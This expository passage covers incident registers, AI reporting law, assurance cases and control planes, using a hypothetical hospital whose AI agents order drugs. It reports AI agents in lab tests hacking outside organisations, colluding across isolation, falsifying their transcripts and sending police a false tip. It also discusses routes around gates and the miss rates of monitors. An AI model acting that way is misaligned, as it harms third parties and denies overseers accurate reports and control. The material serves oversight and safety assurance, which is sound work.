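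The people who handled the July alert didn't know how significant the agents' communication was. A shared register might have brought the three warnings together, but only if somebody with the authority to keep the tests stopped had read it. The correction of 5 July closed the known route without establishing that there were no others, so the hospital's entry for a correction needs a test and a date.

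OpenAI has since started paging staff day and night for the most severe alerts. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The company is also defining who may stop a run and who may restart it. OpenAI claims its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach. This may be true, but the company improved that monitoring using what it learned from the same incident, so the claim needs testing on events the monitor's developers haven't seen.

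Anthropic found its first three incidents only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, six of which had led to unauthorised access to three organisations. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on the first day of the review and notified the organisations four days later. The two organisations it could reach had noticed nothing, so a register that relied on victims' reports would have had no entry for either.

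Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, but this isn't a safeguard's failure rate, because many of the runs probably never tried to reach anything outside and so placed no demand on the safeguard. The review was also incomplete. SecurityWeek reports that in August, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic found another batch of affected runs, which contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using its model Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

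Finding all four again is limited evidence that the search is thorough, because a search that catches only 47 per cent of such incidents would still find all four 5 per cent of the time. The hospital can test its own searches better by placing, say, 60 fictitious incidents in a copy of its log. If a search finds all 60, it probably catches at least 95 per cent of similar incidents.

A company called Irregular provided the environment for Anthropic's tests and also ran the tests in which Meta's and Google's models hacked other companies. Irregular told the Associated Press that Meta's case involved the problem Anthropic had already disclosed. The three companies' incidents are therefore not independent. If anyone had noticed Anthropic's first incident in January and told Irregular's other customers, they could have checked their own tests months earlier, just as TWA's pilots could have been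 warned about the mountain.

The delays would also mislead anyone who sorted a register by date of disclosure. Hacks by Google's model in May and an OpenAI agent's presence inside an Australian government portal on 18 June both became public in September, so the register would appear to show a cluster of failures that month. A register needs the date of the event, the date somebody noticed it and the date of disclosure.

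Anthropic responded by promising continuous monitoring of test transcripts and stricter checks on its vendors. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company also paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. By October, Anthropic had found some minor cases, including a false tip that a model sent to the Philadelphia police in July. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* reports that Anthropic then decided to cut off internet access for all internal tests until it had confirmed that its safeguards worked. The Associated Press lists no corrective action by Meta or Google.

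### What the outside investigators could check

In the OpenAI case, outsiders were able to check part of the company's account. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

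They also found that about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated misrepresented some of what the agent had done, though the false passages they saw were small. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors finally read. These statements are hard to reconcile without knowing which records each one covers. Either way, the hospital should base each entry on records that the agent can't write, such as the pharmacy's own log.

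The investigation didn't cover OpenAI's response to the incident or its planned corrections, so the report can't confirm the company's account of the missed warnings. OpenAI could remove non-public information, although the investigators say they disclosed every removal that was important to their conclusions. They delegated much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. They also admit that, while drafting, they considered whether a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting investigators again. A hospital that wants an outsider to investigate a death should settle the scope and the right to publish before the investigation begins.

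### Public registers

The hospital could try to learn from other people's failures by reading two public registers. The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, lets anyone submit published reports of harm or near harm, which editors review. The OECD's monitor collects news articles automatically and uses AI to sort them into incidents, in which harm occurred, and hazards, in which it could have.

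OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) shows how such an entry can go out of date. Its summary, marked as AI-generated, covers three organisations and events between April and July, but not the fourth incident, from January. The entry also carries a warning that it doesn't represent the OECD's official views.

Both registers are useful for hazard analysis because a team can search them for failures it hasn't thought of. They can't provide a failure rate, because they depend mostly on what journalists find out and don't record how many actions or demands went well. An 80 mg order that a nurse stopped in time would almost certainly not appear in either register.

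### Legal duties to report

Most reporting duties in AI law fall on the companies that develop or supply AI, but the EU's AI Act also imposes them on the organisations that use it. Under Article 26, a hospital that identifies a serious incident with a high-risk system must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The table compares the duties of developers and suppliers.

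| Law | Who must report, and what | Deadline | Recipient | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems: death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or widespread breaches | National market surveillance authority | No general duty to publish |
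| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models: tampering with or theft of a model, or loss of control, that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services | An anonymised annual summary, from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers: a list close to California's | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | An annual report by that office |

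California's law has applied since 1 January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Articles 26 and 73 will take practical effect when the EU's delayed rules for high-risk systems apply, in December 2027, or August 2028 for medical devices.

The Hugging Face intrusion shows how high these thresholds are. It was a loss of control, but nobody was killed or injured, so the loss-of-control provision in California's law doesn't apply. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents' altered transcripts might qualify, but lawyers could dispute each condition. Article 73 wouldn't cover the case because a model in an internal test is not a high-risk system on the market. Article 55 separately requires providers of the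 most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

For the hospital, EU law on medical devices may be more useful than the AI Act. The AI Act counts an event as an incident only if it led to harm. The device law also covers malfunctions that *might* have led to death or a serious decline in health, so a manufacturer may have to report a gate that released an overdose even if a nurse caught it. When the AI is part of a medical device, Article 73 of the AI Act largely leaves the reporting of such harm to the device law.

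None of these duties ensures that the hospital hears about a near miss at another customer's site. Its contract should require the supplier to pass on such reports within a few days, together with the number of orders and demands at each site. If ten hospital groups of the same size pooled their registers, they would have 18,250 demands a year. A year without reports would then rule out miss rates above 0.027 per cent, which is five times the target, compared with 50 times for one group alone. Five such years would support the target only if all ten groups kept the same gate, monitor and agents' model throughout, but the models change every month.

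## Assembling the assurance case and keeping it valid

The hospital now has a proof, test results, an auditor's report, signed logs and an incident register. Its board has to decide whether this evidence justifies letting AI agents order drugs. An assurance case brings the evidence together in one argument. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim is about safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

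### Claims, arguments and two judgements

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "every agent's order passes through the gate". Evidence is a concrete fact, such as the result of comparing two logs. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Large claims rest on smaller ones, so the case forms a tree with evidence at the ends of its branches.

Bloomfield and Rushby say a case should judge both how safe the system is and how confident people can be in that assessment. For the hospital, the first might be "no more than one serious harm in ten years" and the second "95 per cent confident", which means expecting to be wrong one time in twenty.

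Assessors should tell the board how wrong they might be as well as how likely they are to be wrong, because a 5 per cent chance of error can add more to the expected harm than the other 95 per cent. Suppose they are 95 per cent confident that the control plane will let through no more than 0.1 harmful orders a year, the most the group tolerates, but it would let through ten a year if they were wrong. The average could then be as high as 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 10, or about 0.6 a year, which is six times the tolerated rate.

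Doubts about subclaims also add up. If a claim needs five subclaims and the assessors are 95 per cent confident in each, their doubt about the claim could be as high as 25 per cent. To guarantee 95 per cent confidence in the claim, they would need 99 per cent confidence in each subclaim.

### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, allows only five kinds of step in an argument: making a vague claim precise, replacing one claim with another that supports it, splitting a claim into parts, calculating a value, and attaching evidence. Each step should normally be deductive, meaning that if the subclaims are true, the claim above them must be true.

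For example, if every agent's order passes through the gate, and the gate releases no order above the configured ceiling, then no agent's order above that ceiling reaches the pharmacy. Concluding that no patient gets an overdose also requires the claim that the ceilings and weights are right, and writing the argument deductively forces somebody to add it.

In the method's next step, the assessor judges how much each piece of evidence should change their belief, and whether it would also fit the opposite claim. Suppose they think there is a 20 per cent chance that agents are using a route around the gate, and three months of log comparisons then find nothing. Their estimate should fall to about 2.4 per cent if the comparisons would miss such a route one time in ten, but only to 18 per cent if they would miss it nine times in ten because the agents' orders appear under doctors' names.

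Bloomfield and Rushby also distinguish a measurement from the useful claim drawn from it. Getting from the measurement "the comparison found no unmatched order" to the useful claim "no agent's order reached the pharmacy by another route" requires a theory about how orders leave traces in the pharmacy's log. They think AI evaluation mostly lacks such theories, so a good test score is often weak evidence of how a system will behave in service.

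A defeater is a recorded doubt about any part of the case. It may concern a claim itself or the link between a claim and its evidence. Before the case is finished, its builders have to refute each defeater with its own argument or accept it as a residual risk. Refuted defeaters stay in the file, where a later reviewer with the same doubt can find the answer. The builders should consider the case finished only when they cannot think of any new information that would change their judgement.

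### A fragment for the hospital

The hospital's first draft of its top claim reads: "The control plane lets through seriously harmful orders at a rate of no more than one in ten years." The claim applies to the group's adult wards, using gate 4.2, dose table 31, monitor 7 and the agents' model of 1 March, with up to 50,000 orders a day and a pharmacist always on duty. Five subclaims support the top claim.

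| Subclaim | Evidence | Defeater | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Routes:** every agent's order passes through the gate | Testers found no other connection; auditors compared the complete logs and caught a planted order | An agent could work in a doctor's open browser session | Refuted: staff must now tap a badge for each order, and testers could not get an agent past this |
| **Rules:** the gate releases no order that breaks a loaded rule | A proof; 5,466 harmful test orders without a miss; attestation of the gate and dose table | Two orders sent at the same moment could each pass | Refuted: the gate now handles one order per patient at a time, and 10,000 simultaneous pairs caused no error |
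| **Facts:** the weights and ceilings are right for the patients | A pharmacist checked the dose table; auditors reweighed 300 patients and found no serious error | Staff guess some weights at night | Accepted as a residual risk, with a second weighing before high-risk orders |
| **Judgement:** the monitor catches enough of the harmful orders that no rule covers | The monitor missed 50 of 1,000 harmful test orders | Reviewers found that 30 per cent of harmful orders break no rule | Stands |
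| **Demand:** agents propose no more than 15 harmful orders a day | Pharmacists found 3 harmful orders in 30,000; staff count refusals daily | An update to the agents' model could raise the number | Refuted: the gate refuses orders from any model version that the case does not list |

The board can't resolve the standing defeater by accepting it, because the monitor would still let through about 27 of the roughly 550 harmful orders a year that break no rule, and the group tolerates only 0.1 a year. The table doesn't count any orders the doctor would catch, but even a doctor who caught nine in ten of those 27 would miss nearly three a year.

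The hospital therefore must narrow the claim to what the other evidence supports: "On the adult wards, gate 4.2 with dose table 31 releases no agent's order that takes a patient's total dose above the configured ceiling for the recorded weight, and no agent's order reaches the pharmacy by another route." This narrower claim follows from the subclaims about routes and rules. It does not depend on the monitor or the demand rate, and the words "recorded weight" leave the guessed weights outside it. It also no longer covers how often patients come to harm.

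A narrower claim requires narrower permissions for the agents. The board might let the agents renew existing orders and leave the choice of new drugs to staff, but it would first need to know how many harmful renewals break no rule. The narrower claim, even if true, doesn't justify approving the full service.

A smaller deployment also reduces the harm a wrong decision can do. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking how much harm a bad decision could do before anyone detects it, and whether the organisation could recover. If the hospital starts on one ward, with a pharmacist reviewing every order before the first dose, it may discover its mistake before any patient is injured. Starting on every ward at once may injure several patients before anyone notices.

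### Paperwork and confirmation bias

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's Nimrod Review (2009) found that the people who prepared it assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway", because the type had flown for 30 years, and treated the case as a box-ticking exercise. The contractor, BAE Systems, had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open when it handed over its work. A careful case should have found the danger of leaking fuel reaching a very hot pipe.

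The hospital could easily make the same mistake. After six quiet months on the wards, everyone may believe that the agents are safe and treat the assurance case as paperwork to finish before the next board meeting.

Nancy Leveson, whose method the hospital used for its hazard analysis, made a broader criticism in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She argued that people asked to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away the rest. She recommended trying to show that the system is unsafe instead. She also found little evidence about whether safety cases make systems safer. Defenders of safety cases should take this seriously, since they require evidence from others.

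Size makes an assurance case harder to review. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar et al., 2025) cites an air traffic control case that may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers who have to search for the argument in a file that long may end up commenting on the file's presentation instead.

Bloomfield and Rushby agree that complacency and confirmation bias are the main hazards of assurance. Their remedies include defeaters and the counter-case, which is an argument for the opposite claim. In the hospital's counter-case, the claim would be that an agent's order will seriously harm a patient within a year. The only evidence needed would be the 550 orders that break no rule and the monitor's 5 per cent miss rate, and a board member who read those two figures would see that the original top claim had failed.

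Writing defeaters can become a formality too, if the builders list only doubts they already know how to answer. The hospital should pay an outside pharmacist and an outside engineer to write their own defeaters before they see the builders' list. It should then count how many of these outside doubts changed the design or the claim. If none did, the outsiders may have held back their criticism.

For readers who will never open the full case, Bloomfield and Rushby expect the evaluators to write a short "sentencing statement" that explains why the system is safe enough and how to use it. The hospital's might read:

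"Agents may renew existing orders on the adult wards until 30 June. The gate enforces the dose ceilings for recorded weights. We have no adequate evidence that the control plane detects a wrong drug or a wrong diagnosis, so a pharmacist must review every renewal before the first dose. The duty pharmacist may halt the agents at any time. This decision lapses if anyone changes the agents' model, the gate or its rules."

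A ward manager can read this in a minute and notice if the ward is doing something it doesn't permit. Good documents still depend on people willing to act on them. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, the blogger thezvi quotes David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before he resigned. Robinson argues that rules and laws are not enough and that people need to talk about culture.

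### Language models as reviewers

A hospital short of expert reviewers may want a language model to look for gaps in its assurance case. Yu and colleagues tested four models from 2024 and early 2025 on four published cases, including one for a pain-relief pump for patients. Each model reviewed each case against each of four criteria, such as whether the argument was clear and whether it could be defeated. The researchers used three styles of prompt and ran each combination five times, producing 960 reviews. One of them rated every review from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) for how informative, coherent and useful it was.

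The prompt made a large difference to the ratings, where lower is better. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 1.95, the best overall, when its prompt included step-by-step instructions and an example of a finished review. With a bare request, it averaged 2.92 and GPT-4o averaged 3.59. The reviews were rated worse for usefulness than for informativeness, so a detailed review wasn't necessarily much help.

In the pump's assurance case, DeepSeek-R1 correctly flagged the claim "Overinfusion is mitigated" as having no evidence under it. Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged it too, but also wrongly flagged the claim about underinfusion, apparently because both claims had the same label. All four models sometimes reported problems that did not exist, and all of them missed some unsupported claims.

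The models also scored the cases themselves, and their scores agreed with each other about as often as they would by chance. Fleiss' kappa ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is chance. A hospital that asks one model for a score out of five therefore learns little about its case.

Newer models may well do better. The study's greater weakness is that it had no agreed list of the real flaws in each case, so it can't show what share of them the models found. The hospital can measure this by planting flaws in a copy of its own case. It might delete the evidence for one subclaim, attach test results from gate 4.1 to a claim about gate 4.2, and remove the words "recorded weight" from the top claim. A model that finds most of the planted flaws is worth using as an assistant, but a person should check its findings, and nobody should treat a lack of findings as approval.

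### Which changes reopen the case

The hospital's agents get a new model every month, so an assurance case that takes a year to revise would nearly always describe a system that no longer exists. Each change should reopen only the subclaims it could affect.

| Change | Subclaims that reopen | Work before the change reaches every ward |
|---|---|---|
| New agents' model | Demand, judgement, routes | Sample the new model's proposals; test the monitor on them; let the new model search for ways around the gate |
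| Edited rule or dose table | Rules, facts | Rerun the proofs; compare the old and new rules; have a pharmacist calculate example verdicts |
| New tool for the agents | Routes, facts, demand | Repeat the hazard analysis; check which data the tool can edit |
| Refusals suddenly rise or fall | Demand, judgement | Find the cause; take a new sample; recalculate the target |
| Incident | The subclaim that failed, and any that share its cause | Establish the cause, correct it and test the correction |

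Only the subclaims about routes and rules support the reduced claim, so a fall in refusals would not disprove it. The fall would still matter to the board, which accepted the remaining risk on the basis of a particular demand rate. The case should therefore record the facts the board relied on as well as those the claim depends on.

Some changes happen unannounced, such as staff no longer doing the second weighing, so each subclaim should have an expiry date and an owner. Bloomfield and Rushby report progress on tools that feed new analysis results into a case automatically. Such tools could attach last night's proof results to the subclaim about rules and mark that subclaim as open if the proof failed. Some of these tools are still immature, and none can determine whether a new kind of patient makes an old hazard analysis obsolete.

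Suspending the agents should be easier than restarting them. At the hospital, the duty pharmacist can halt the agents without asking anyone. The rules should also require a halt, with staff taking over prescribing, if the log comparison finds an order that bypassed the gate or if the register shows two confirmed misses with separate causes in a year. Only the medical director should be able to restart the agents, and only after the owner of each reopened subclaim has signed for it. The manager responsible for the agents' savings should have no say in the decision.

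The voluntary steps in US federal guidance on AI training and evaluation similarly include confirming containment before agents resume work, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

An incident such as a failed stop has to reopen part of the case even if nobody was hurt. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security* reports that an automatic stop failed during an OpenAI training run on 20 September 2026, and that engineers ended the run by hand about two and a half hours later. In that time the hospital's agents would place about 5,200 orders. After a similar failure, the hospital could no longer rely on its earlier successful drills, and the sentencing statement's promise that the pharmacist can halt the agents would be in doubt.

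### How far AI developers have gone

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most capable models be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. The proposal did not cover companies that build products on those models. A hospital or its supplier would therefore have to write its own safety case for the ward, even if the model's developer had a good one.

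OpenAI publicly adopted the idea after the Hugging Face incident. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, states that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The company calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

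The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three* points out that the guidelines cover only training, not the use of models inside the company or by customers. They recommend tamper-proof transcripts and alerts that can pause a run automatically. These safeguards are sensible, but a safety case also needs an argument, backed by evidence, that together they keep a stated risk below a stated limit.

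By November, OpenAI was describing safety cases as one of its new processes. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and from there to customers. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, and a board committee may oversee them. This wording doesn't specify which decisions get further review, so the hospital should avoid "may" in its own rules.

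That month OpenAI also announced Control Room, a supervisory control plane for its research. The company describes it as a central system that tracks every research job that runs a model and can stop the model's output (*Control Room*). Before producing output, the software running the model checks the job's identifier with Control Room. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that every job involving agents must link to an approved safety case. The hospital's rule that the gate refuses unlisted model versions works in much the same way, and it keeps a case from becoming a file that nobody consults.

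Control Room stops output within 35 seconds of an instruction, but the 35 seconds don't include the time people or monitors need to notice a problem and decide to act. If Control Room itself fails, it denies all requests, which is tolerable for experiments but not for insulin orders.

Raj describes safety cases for the jobs that Control Room supervises, but not one for Control Room itself. Such a case would need, among other things, evidence that no model runs outside the system. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that OpenAI continually checks for this. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not disclosed independent performance results, the number of jobs stopped or how many stops were false alarms, so an outsider can judge the design but can't estimate how often it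 fails.

The closest published model for a control plane's case may be *A sketch of an AI control safety case*, by Korbak, Clymer, Hilton and colleagues (2025). In it, an imaginary developer argues that the safeguards around an AI agent it uses internally will stop the agent from leaking sensitive data. A red team builds versions of the agent that try to get past the safeguards. The developer then has to show that the red team tried hard enough, that the safeguards work as well in service as in the test, and that it has extrapolated cautiously. The hospital could use this structure for its monitor, but the paper's system is hypothetical, so the paper has no results that the hospital could use as evidence.

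Outside challenge has gone further than published cases. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says they will get access to internal models and systems. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists four claims that Apollo will test: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. These claims are specific enough for an outsider to find them false. OpenAI says the work complements its safety cases.

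The terms limit what the public will learn. Apollo can't publish what it learned only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removal affects its conclusions. thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues their access falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September. The hospital's outside reviewers should have the right to publish any defeater that still stands, together with the hospital's reply.
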